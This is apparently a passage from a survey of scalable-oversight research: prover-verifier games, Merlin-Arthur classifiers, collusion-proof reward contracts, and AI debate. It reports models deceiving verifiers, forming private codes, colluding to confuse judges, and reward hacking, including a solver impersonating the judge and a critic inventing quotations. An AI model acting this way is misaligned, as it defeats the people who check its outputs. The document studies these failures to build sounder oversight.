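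The verifier from the game still accepted every true claim and rejected 99–100% of false ones. A verifier trained with a fully cooperative prover also accepted every true claim, but it rejected no false ones. (The paper labels these rejection rates as precision in its tables, but a verifier that accepts every true claim can't have a precision of zero. The captions call them specificity, which fits.)

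Freezing one player and attacking it is also a good test for self-play. A verifier can be accurate during training because it has learned to spot a quirk in the prover's false messages, and it will fail once the prover drops the quirk.

### Merlin, Arthur and Morgana

Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues (2022) use an opposing prover to address the selector's code in *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers*. Arthur classifies a picture from a small part of it. Merlin chooses a part that will lead Arthur to the right class, and Morgana chooses one that will lead him to a wrong one. Arthur doesn't know who sent the part, and he may answer "don't know".

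In their example, pictures of boats and islands both contain sea and sky. Merlin could send a piece of sea for every boat and a piece of sky for every island, and Arthur would be right every time, although neither piece is evidence of the class. Morgana defeats this code by sending the sky from a boat picture. Arthur then learns to answer "don't know" to both sea and sky, so Merlin has to send part of the boat instead. The punctuation code fails the same way, because Morgana can take a comma from a negative review.

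The method also gives a numerical guarantee. Let c be Arthur's error rate with Merlin and m the rate at which Morgana fools him, each measured on the class where it is worse. The precision of a feature is the chance that another picture containing it belongs to the same class. With two equally common classes, the average precision of Merlin's features is at least

1 − c − km/(1 − c + km),

where k depends on the data and on how good Morgana is at finding the features that Merlin uses. If c and m are both 5% and k = 1, the precision is at least 90%. If k = 6, the guarantee drops to 71%.

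Wäldchen and colleagues illustrate a large k with pictures of fish and fruit. The first class has six pictures with one fish each and one picture with six fruits. The second has six pictures with one fruit each and one with six fish. Each fish appears once in each class, so its precision is only 50%. Yet Merlin can use fish to signal the first class, and Morgana can exploit this only in the single picture with six fish. They can't currently confirm that k is small for a given dataset. They expect finding such a set of features would be hard for Merlin, but leave the question open.

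They also tried to make Merlin hide a biased decision. Using census records, they trained the classifier to accept only men and penalised Merlin for sending the entry for sex. Without Morgana, Merlin sent education for men and working hours for women, so Arthur could tell a person's sex from which entry it received. When training also required Arthur to resist Morgana, Merlin went back to sending the entry for sex. A larger penalty stopped that, but accuracy fell to 45%, close to chance.

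The researchers had removed marital status and family relationship from the records because both are strongly correlated with sex. With them included, Merlin could use them to convey sex. An opponent therefore prevents arbitrary codes, but not the use of proxies that actually carry the information. An auditor using this method also needs a Morgana about as capable as the Merlin under test. *Neural Concept Verifier* (2025) builds on the same framework but has the players exchange encoded concepts.

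### Helpful and sneaky provers

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI applied the idea to language models in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. The prover writes solutions to school arithmetic problems with known answers. Its prompt assigns it one of two roles. A helpful prover should write a convincing correct solution, and a sneaky prover should write a convincing wrong one. A smaller verifier scores how likely each solution is to be correct.

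1. The verifier learns to rank correct solutions above incorrect ones, using solutions from the original prover and from the provers of all earlier rounds.
2. The prover trains in both roles against the fixed verifier.
3. The new solutions join the verifier's training data, and both models restart from their original weights for the next round.

The verifier thus commits first in each round. Kirchner and colleagues prove a result similar to that of Anil and colleagues, but their proof assumes that the prover can produce any solution, and real language models don't meet this condition.

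The size of the verifier, measured by training compute, made a large difference.

| Verifier's compute relative to the prover's | Result |
|---|---|
| 1/10,000 | Unstable training and weak, hard-to-read provers |
| 1/1,000 to about 1/60 | The helpful prover improved, and the sneaky one had more trouble fooling the verifier |
| Equal | The verifier didn't become more robust, and solutions were accurate but hard to read |

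Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a sneaky prover can predict the mistakes of a verifier very similar to itself. This gives some support to keeping the two different, although the researchers can't rule out that poorly chosen training settings caused their result.

In separate attacks, they trained new sneaky provers that didn't share weights with a helpful one. After the initial round, none fooled a verifier with 1/100 of the prover's compute within 8,000 steps. Against a verifier with 1/1,000 of the compute, two of the three kinds of attack succeeded until round four.

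Training also depended on the prover's reward. One version put the role first, giving −2 to any solution that didn't fit its role and the verifier's score to any that did. Training went worse with it than with a version that put convincingness first, giving −1 to any solution that scored below average, whatever its answer. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that under the first version the prover quickly adopted a different style for each role, so the verifier could tell the roles apart without checking the arithmetic. If so, the style worked much like a private code, even with an opponent in the game. The second version penalised a sneaky style that the verifier could easily recognise.

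People given 45 seconds per solution judged the helpful prover's work faster and more accurately in later rounds of training. By the end, its solutions were as easy to check as the original model's and more often correct. A prover trained only for correct answers was even more accurate, but its solutions eventually became unintelligible. Kirchner and colleagues call the helpful prover's lower accuracy a legibility tax. They suspect that training one model to solve the problem and another to rewrite the solution would reduce this tax.

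*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) tries this division of labour with 7-billion-parameter Llama models as solver and translator. A faithful translator must keep the solver's answer while making the solution easier for the verifier to check. The main experiments used a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier because readability improved little with a 0.5-billion-parameter one.

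These methods still need known answers for training, so they don't replace an answer key for a setter's new problems. A designer could train the verifier on existing problems and then use it on new ones, but Kirchner and colleagues did not test whether the verifier would work on other kinds of problem.

### Letting the verifier ask questions

Anil and colleagues analyse a game in which the prover sends a single message. In *Neural Interactive Proofs*, Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) show that the guarantee for a verifier that commits first also depends on restrictions, such as not allowing the prover to randomise. When they relax these restrictions, reaching the equilibrium is neither necessary nor sufficient for a sound checking method.

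Their own version restores the link between equilibria and sound checking by allowing several rounds of messages and making each player's loss depend on the verifier's worst-case error rather than its average error. A verifier that fails on one program in a thousand has a low average error, but a prover that can find that program will fool it every time.

Questions help the verifier because the prover can't prepare for them. Hammond and Adam-Day trained verifiers to judge whether two graphs (networks of points and links) have the same structure. Some verifiers could pick a random point in one graph and ask the prover for a matching point in the other. These verifiers learned to classify the pairs almost perfectly, while those that received a single message did not improve.

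In another version, the verifier questions two provers that can't communicate and compares their answers. The provers may agree on a strategy beforehand, so the guarantee has to hold against any joint plan. If the provers could see each other's messages, the verifier would lose the benefit of cross-examination.

A more realistic test used GPT-4o as the prover and the smaller GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, which had to decide whether a Python program met its specification. Half of the programs contained an inserted bug, typically a change of about seven characters. The versions with several rounds of questions and either one or two provers improved accuracy by around 11% over a verifier trained alone. The two-prover version also had the fewest programs that the verifier misjudged in all ten attempts.

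The comparison may overstate the benefit. The lone verifier learned to reject too many programs because it trained only on cases it had already classified correctly. When Hammond and Adam-Day replaced some of its guesses with the true answers during training, it became much more accurate, while the interactive versions changed little on average. Their experiments also minimised average error, although the theory concerns the worst case.

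Hammond and Adam-Day also study zero-knowledge proofs, in which the verifier learns only whether a claim is true. To encourage this, a weak third model tries to imitate the conversation without access to the prover, and training rewards the prover for conversations this model can imitate. A private code carrying any other information would make the conversation harder to imitate. In the graph experiment, increasing this reward tended to reduce the difference between real and imitated conversations, but did not reliably remove it.

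### Contracts that make collusion unprofitable

Jean Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986) studies a similar problem in organisations, where an employer hires a supervisor to report on a worker. If the supervisor finds evidence that the job was easy, the worker would pay to keep it hidden, because the employer pays more for hard jobs. The employer can prevent this bribe by paying the supervisor at least as much for the evidence as the worker could offer to suppress it. Economists call such a contract collusion-proof.

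Suppose a self-play scheme adds a checker that looks for worthless tasks. The setter earns 0.8 if a worthless task enters training and nothing if the checker reports it. The checker earns w for a report, which must contain evidence that the designer can confirm, such as a program that gives two different outputs. Hiding the task earns the pair 0.8 in total and reporting it earns them w, so honest reporting is at least as good for them if

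w ≥ 0.8.

Models can't pay bribes in the ordinary sense. If the designer trains the checker separately, using only the checker's own reward, even a small w gives it an incentive to report. The full inequality matters when the two models share a reward, or when they interact repeatedly and can learn to reciprocate.

A setter also differs from Tirole's worker in that it chooses what kind of task to write. Suppose a useful task earns the setter 0.5 and the checker nothing. If w is 0.8, the pair earns more when the setter deliberately writes worthless tasks for the checker to report. Preventing that requires w to be at most 0.5, which contradicts the inequality above.

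Random audits can resolve the conflict. Suppose the designer independently examines 10% of the tasks that the checker accepts. When an audit finds a worthless one, the setter earns nothing and the checker loses 3. Hiding a worthless task now earns the pair 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.42 on average, so any reward that satisfies

0.42 ≤ w ≤ 0.5

makes reporting at least as profitable as hiding, and useful tasks at least as profitable as either.

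## Debate: when one model chooses the question another must settle

Random audits work only if the designer can recognise a worthless task or a wrong answer on inspection. Debate addresses cases where that is too difficult. Two models argue before a weaker judge and narrow their dispute until it depends on something the judge can check. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it in *AI safety via debate* (2018) for training models on questions that people can't judge directly. Each debater also acts as a setter, because it chooses the question its opponent must settle next when it challenges one part of an argument.

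### Narrowing a dispute

The debaters, Alice and Bob, see a question and state their answers, which may be the same. They then take turns making short statements, and the judge picks a winner. The winner scores 1 and the loser scores −1, so the game is zero-sum.

Irving and colleagues use counting primes as one example. Suppose Alice claims that there are 26 primes from 1 to 100, when there are 25. In each round she has to divide her count between two halves of the range, and Bob chooses which half to dispute.

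| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count |
|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 26 | 25 |
| 51–100 | 11 | 10 |
| 76–100 | 5 | 4 |
| 89–100 | 3 | 2 |
| 89–94 | 2 | 1 |
| 89–91 | 2 | 1 |
| 91 | 1 | 0 |

Alice's total is too high, so her count for at least one half must be too high. The judge only has to add each pair of counts and, at the end, check whether 91 is prime. It equals 7 × 13, so Alice loses. Doubling the range adds only one round, so a short debate can settle a count that would take far too long to check in full. But Bob has to know in every round which half contains the error.

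### Theorem and conjecture

Irving and colleagues describe the power of debate using complexity theory, which classifies problems by how much time or memory a computer needs to solve them. The class PSPACE contains problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially, meaning no faster than a fixed power of the question's length, even if the number of steps grows exponentially. They prove that for any problem in PSPACE, a designer can choose a polynomial-time judge such that perfect play, over a polynomial number of statements, gives the right answer.

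The proof relies on the standard fact that every problem in PSPACE is equivalent to asking whether Alice can make a statement such that, whatever Bob replies, she can make another, and so on, until a quick check comes out in her favour. This is the same as asking whether she has a winning strategy in a debate whose judge runs that check.

The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that the judge never makes a mistake. For real models and human judges, Irving and colleagues rely on the conjecture that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If the conjecture is true, they hope that both debaters will be honest at every Nash equilibrium and that training can find one. They also say training might fail because debaters who have both become honest may forget how to expose lies, and then one of them can start lying and win for a while.

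The paper's one experiment used an image classifier as the judge. The classifier could see only six pixels of a handwritten digit, and it identified 59.4% of digits when the pixels were random. When an honest debater and a liar took turns choosing the pixels, the honest debater won 88.9% of the time. The liar had to name a false digit in advance, and without that rule the honest debater won 74.4% of the time. A search program played both debaters, so the experiment supports the conjecture in a simple case but doesn't show that trained debaters would become honest.

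### What would bring collusion back

In a zero-sum debate, Alice and Bob can't both gain from a lie, because if Bob leaves Alice's lie unchallenged, he gives up a win. This protection is lost if their total reward can vary. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters when both act honestly, but rejected the idea because the designer can't independently test for honesty. The debaters could tell consistent lies and both collect the reward. A bonus for agreement would have the same weakness.

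Rewarding length also gives the debaters a shared interest in prolonging the debate. Suppose each receives a reward of 0.02 for every statement that either of them makes. An extra 100 statements then add 2 to each debater's reward, as much as the difference between winning and losing, so even a debater with a decisive argument would do better to hold it back.

Penalizing length can cause the opposite problem. In tests of debate with human participants, described in *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano noticed that a dishonest debater could stall by repeatedly raising the same question. They therefore made debaters give up a small part of their score to choose where the debate went next. The game stays zero-sum if the opponent receives those points. If nobody receives them, both debaters keep more of their score by stopping early, even if one of them has left a lie unchallenged.

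Both debaters may also prefer to confuse the judge. Suppose a judge who can't follow the arguments gives each debater a reward of 0.3 instead of picking a winner. The table lists Alice's average reward first, then Bob's.

| | Bob argues clearly | Bob is confusing |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice argues clearly** | 0, 0 | 1, −1 |
| **Alice is confusing** | −1, 1 | 0.3, 0.3 |

In a single debate, each debater does better by arguing clearly, whatever the other does, but repeated play changes this. Suppose both collude by arguing confusingly until one argues clearly, after which both argue clearly forever. If each future debate counts δ times as much as the one before, continuing to collude is worth 0.3/(1 − δ), while arguing clearly is worth 1 now and nothing later. Collusion is therefore stable if δ is at least 0.7.

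Repetition alone is harmless because it doesn't change optimal play in a zero-sum game, as Irving and colleagues point out. Here, the debaters would have nothing to gain from confusion if an undecided debate gave them a reward of 0. A designer can also train on each debate's reward separately and give the debaters no memory of earlier debates, which in effect sets δ to 0.

### Obfuscated arguments

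Opposed rewards give Bob a reason to expose Alice's error, but he may not be able to find it. In tests on physics questions, Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument whose fatal error was very hard to find. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

They give a recipe in formal logic. To defend a false claim F, Alice picks a statement A that is as likely to be true as false, and asserts both A and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these is false, the second if A is true and the first if A is false. Alice can then split each part again using another uncertain statement, so that a true part yields two true parts and a false part yields one true and one false. After seven rounds, one of the 128 parts is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one. If neither debater can settle the uncertain statements, both know that the argument contains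 an error, but neither knows where.

Suppose an argument has 100 subclaims, all of which must be true, and the judge has time to check one. Alice earns 1 if that subclaim is true and −1 if it is false.

| Alice's argument | Who chooses the subclaim | Chance of finding an error | Alice's average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | Anyone | 0% | 1 |
| One false subclaim, which Bob can identify | Bob | 100% | −1 |
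| One false subclaim, which nobody can identify | Bob, at random | 1% | 0.98 |

The obfuscated argument earns almost as much reward as the sound one and looks almost the same to the judge. If the judge starts out thinking the two are equally likely, then checks one subclaim at random and finds it true, the probability that the argument is obfuscated only drops from 50% to 49.7%. To have a 95% chance of finding the error, the judge would have to check 95 of the 100 subclaims. If Alice splits each of those into another 100, a single check has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding the error.

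Barnes and Christiano also describe a debate about whether RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number, has any prime factors. Quick tests show that it does, but nobody has found them. A dishonest debater can claim that the number has no prime factor below some value X and none above it. To know which claim is false, an honest debater would have to find a factor. The same difficulty lets a setter build factoring tasks backwards, starting from the factors. Barnes and Christiano don't expect this trick to work, because the judge could learn to distrust arguments that depend on factoring. They were more worried by the physics questions, where they saw no clear difference between obfuscated and honest arguments. An honest argument can also be long and depend on every step, and a dishonest opponent can claim that it must contain an error somewhere.

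The problem greatly weakens debate's guarantees. Barnes and Christiano argue that if the debaters can only do polynomial-time computation, the judge can trust only conclusions in MA. This class contains problems where a randomised polynomial-time check can verify a written proof, and it is probably much smaller than PSPACE. Experts often have good reasons for a belief but could not write them out as steps a layperson can check, and debate would not reliably support such beliefs.

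*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which an honest debater needs only polynomially many steps, even against an opponent that uses exponentially many. However, the debaters have to write out the complete argument in a form that people can judge, which gives up the advantage of examining only a small part of it.

### Prover–estimator debate

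*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* still narrows the debate to smaller claims but no longer requires Bob to find the error. Alice, the prover, splits claims into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, estimates the probability that each subclaim is true, and Alice earns rewards by showing that his probabilities are wrong.

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob gives the probability that the answer is yes. The software draws a yes or a no with that probability, and Alice earns a small reward if the draw matches her answer.
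2. Alice states whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. She also splits the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives a probability for every possible combination of true and false subclaims.
4. The software draws one combination from these probabilities and works out whether it would make the claim true (1) or false (0). It subtracts Bob's earlier probability from this result. Alice earns the difference if she said "too low", loses it if she said "too high", and gets 0 if she said "about right".
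5. Alice picks one subclaim, which becomes the next claim, and the players return to step 2.
6. In the last round, a human judgement replaces the draw.

Bob receives the negative of Alice's total. The stakes grow by a factor of ρ from one stage to the next, so inconsistencies found later count for more. With ρ = 4 and a single split, the opening reward is 1/16, the stake at the split is 1/4, and the stake at the final check is 1.

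Suppose again that Alice defends a false claim with 100 subclaims, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob can tell that the claim is false, so he gives it a probability of 0, and Alice doesn't get the opening reward. He then gives a 1% probability to each of the 100 combinations with exactly one false subclaim. All of these combinations make the claim false, which is consistent with his probability of 0, so Alice earns nothing from the split. Finally, she picks one subclaim and says that Bob's 99% probability that it is true is too low. She gains 0.01 if the subclaim is true and loses 0.99 if it is false, for an average of 0.

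In ordinary debate, the same argument earned her 0.98. By contrast, if her claim is true and Bob estimates everything correctly, she earns the opening reward of 1/16, or 0.0625, so she does better by defending true claims.

Bob has to give probabilities for whole combinations because the subclaims are not independent. If he gave each an independent 1% chance of being false, all 100 would be true in 37% of draws. That would contradict his estimate of 0, and Alice could exploit the inconsistency.

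### What fails without stability

Bob can also spread his doubts across the subclaims of a sound argument, so the guarantee for honest provers requires stability. An argument is ρ-stable if, when each subclaim has probability at most ε of being changed from its true value, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε.

A chain of 100 subclaims that must all be true is very unstable. Bob can give each subclaim only a 1% chance of being false and still make the conclusion certainly false, so ρ has to be 100. A claim that most studies of a drug found it effective is more stable if two-thirds of them did. To reverse that conclusion with certainty, Bob would have to give each favourable study a 25% chance of being wrong, so the argument is stable with ρ = 4.

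Now suppose both claims are true and the designer has set the stakes for ρ = 4.

| Alice's true claim rests on | Opening reward that Bob can deny her | What Bob loses at the final check |
|---|---|---|
| A chain of 100 subclaims | 0.0625 | 0.01 |
| A two-thirds majority of studies | 0.0625 | 0.25 |

Bob gains by disputing the chain, and Alice gets 0.01, little more than she would earn on average from an obfuscated false claim. He loses more than he gains by disputing the majority, so he does better by being honest. The designer could protect the chain by setting ρ to 100, but the opening reward would then be only 1/10,000. The reward shrinks further with more rounds, and the number of debates needed for a useful training signal grows as ρ to the power of the number of rounds.

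The theorem needs stability only to protect honest provers. Without it, an estimator can still prevent a dishonest prover from benefiting, but the protocol may reject sound arguments. This is safer than accepting unsound ones, but it could rule out much of mathematics, where one wrong step can invalidate a proof. The paper suggests using Lean for those claims and debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

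By the theorem, the prover answers nearly all questions correctly at any equilibrium where it commits first, provided that on nearly all questions it can answer every subclaim and has a stable argument. An earlier version of the paper defined stability differently and had an error in the main theorem, which the July 2026 version corrects.

The result is still a long way from a training method. The estimator needs somewhat more computation than the prover, and the bound grows with 2³ᵠ, where q is the number of subclaims in a split. This factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten, so a real debate would have to use many small splits instead of one split into 100. The proof also shows that a good estimator exists without showing that training will find one, because it constructs the estimator using the true answers, which might take exponential time to compute.

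### Debate as a training reward

Early experiments often hid information from the judge. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), the debaters could read a short story that the judge saw only through their quotations. According to the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, judges became significantly more accurate as the debaters improved, which did not happen when a single model argued its case. But part of the benefit may have come from finding relevant quotations, which would not help a judge who can already see everything.

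Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested debate on competition mathematics, hiding only the models' private reasoning. One Gemini 2.5 Flash model learned to solve problems and to criticise solutions. A smaller frozen model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, read each solution and critique and voted eight times on whether the final answer was right. The solver's reward was the share of votes that the answer was right, and the critic's reward was the remaining share.

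| Source of the solver's reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge after reading a critique | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

Debate raised peak accuracy by only two points, but it also prevented the later decline. With the judge alone, reward kept rising while accuracy fell. The solver learned to insert text that impersonated the judge or the critic, and by 60% of the way through training almost all its solutions contained such text. With a critic, the judge remained reliable for much longer and accuracy stayed near its peak. Preventing the decline matters more than the higher peak, because a designer without true answers can't tell when to stop training.

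The critic could exploit the judge too. In early runs without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem. Kenton and colleagues limited critiques to between 50 and 150 words, and they think the critic is likely to hack the judge without some such restriction. Even when its prompt told it to confirm correct solutions, the critic learned to attack nearly all of them, because only attacks earned reward. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic began inventing quotations from the solution. Letting the solver reply kept the weakened judge more reliable, although the solver's replies also relied on capital letters and accusations.

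Kenton and colleagues describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues with a less favourable result. The solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to mislead the judge with spurious objections. Kenton and colleagues think some of the difference arose because the starting model could already solve most of the problems.

### Whether the critic needs training

As a substitute for training, Arcadia Alignment, a research group, sampled 50 solutions per question from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 50 critiques of each solution, then selected the ones that did best with a weaker judge. On programming problems, selecting solutions by the judge's verdict alone raised their win rate but lowered their accuracy. Adding a critic reversed the drop in accuracy. Selecting stronger critiques made no measurable difference, so an ordinary prompted critic seemed to be enough.

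In Kenton and colleagues' preliminary runs, by contrast, a frozen critic gave results no better than the judge alone, and they concluded that the critic has to learn alongside the solver. The two findings may be compatible, because a solver in reinforcement learning has thousands of chances to discover what a fixed critic misses, while selection from 50 samples finds only mistakes that the model already makes. Arcadia Alignment's main experiments also covered just 28 questions, too few to detect a small benefit. Adding a round in which the solver replied to the critic raised accuracy on programming problems and visual puzzles but lowered it on Lean proofs.

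In early tests by Kenton and colleagues that allowed draws, debate did no better than the judge alone. A draw could give both debaters a reason to confuse the judge, but the paper doesn't establish why debate didn't help in those tests.

### Which judges benefit

A critic can also help without any training, if the judge can use its input. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) compared debate, in which the critic was free to agree with the answer, with a setting in which a model defended its own answer unopposed. They tested five pairs of debater and judge on programming and logic problems and measured the results with macro-F1, a score that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers.

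Debate raised this score by 7 to 16 points in three pairs and had no clear effect in the other two. Where it helped, the share of wrong answers the judge accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. In those pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two, the critic had no clear advantage, and the judge mostly summarised its objections without verifying them. A single critique provided nearly all the benefit, and further replies made no measurable difference. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, but a designer can measure both conditions with little effort before using debate to label answers.

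*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) also found that AI judges make poor use of debate. This is a concern for self-play, where the judge is nearly always a model. The paper cites a theoretical result that a judge's systematic errors can let dishonest debaters win, and that a varied panel of judges may reduce this risk. Zhou's panel of models from three developers, described earlier, still accepted more wrong answers after training, so variety alone may not be enough.

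### A failed test of prover–estimator debate

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained one-billion-parameter Llama models to play a version of prover–estimator debate about long reading passages. They updated the estimator every round and the prover every fifth round, so that the estimator could adapt to a nearly fixed prover, as the theory recommends. The models became no more truthful and settled into strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or conveyed no information, much like a babbling equilibrium.

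Guan and Hou conclude that incentives that work at equilibrium may not produce behaviour that gradient-based training can learn. Their results are consistent with this, but the experiment is a weak test of the theory. They trained the estimator to match verdicts from stronger language models, whereas in the theoretical game it has no such labels and tries to minimise the prover's reward. Before training, their estimator sometimes failed to output a valid probability. A model that small may not be able to divide an argument into useful subclaims under any reward. A fairer test would first confirm that both models can play the game competently.
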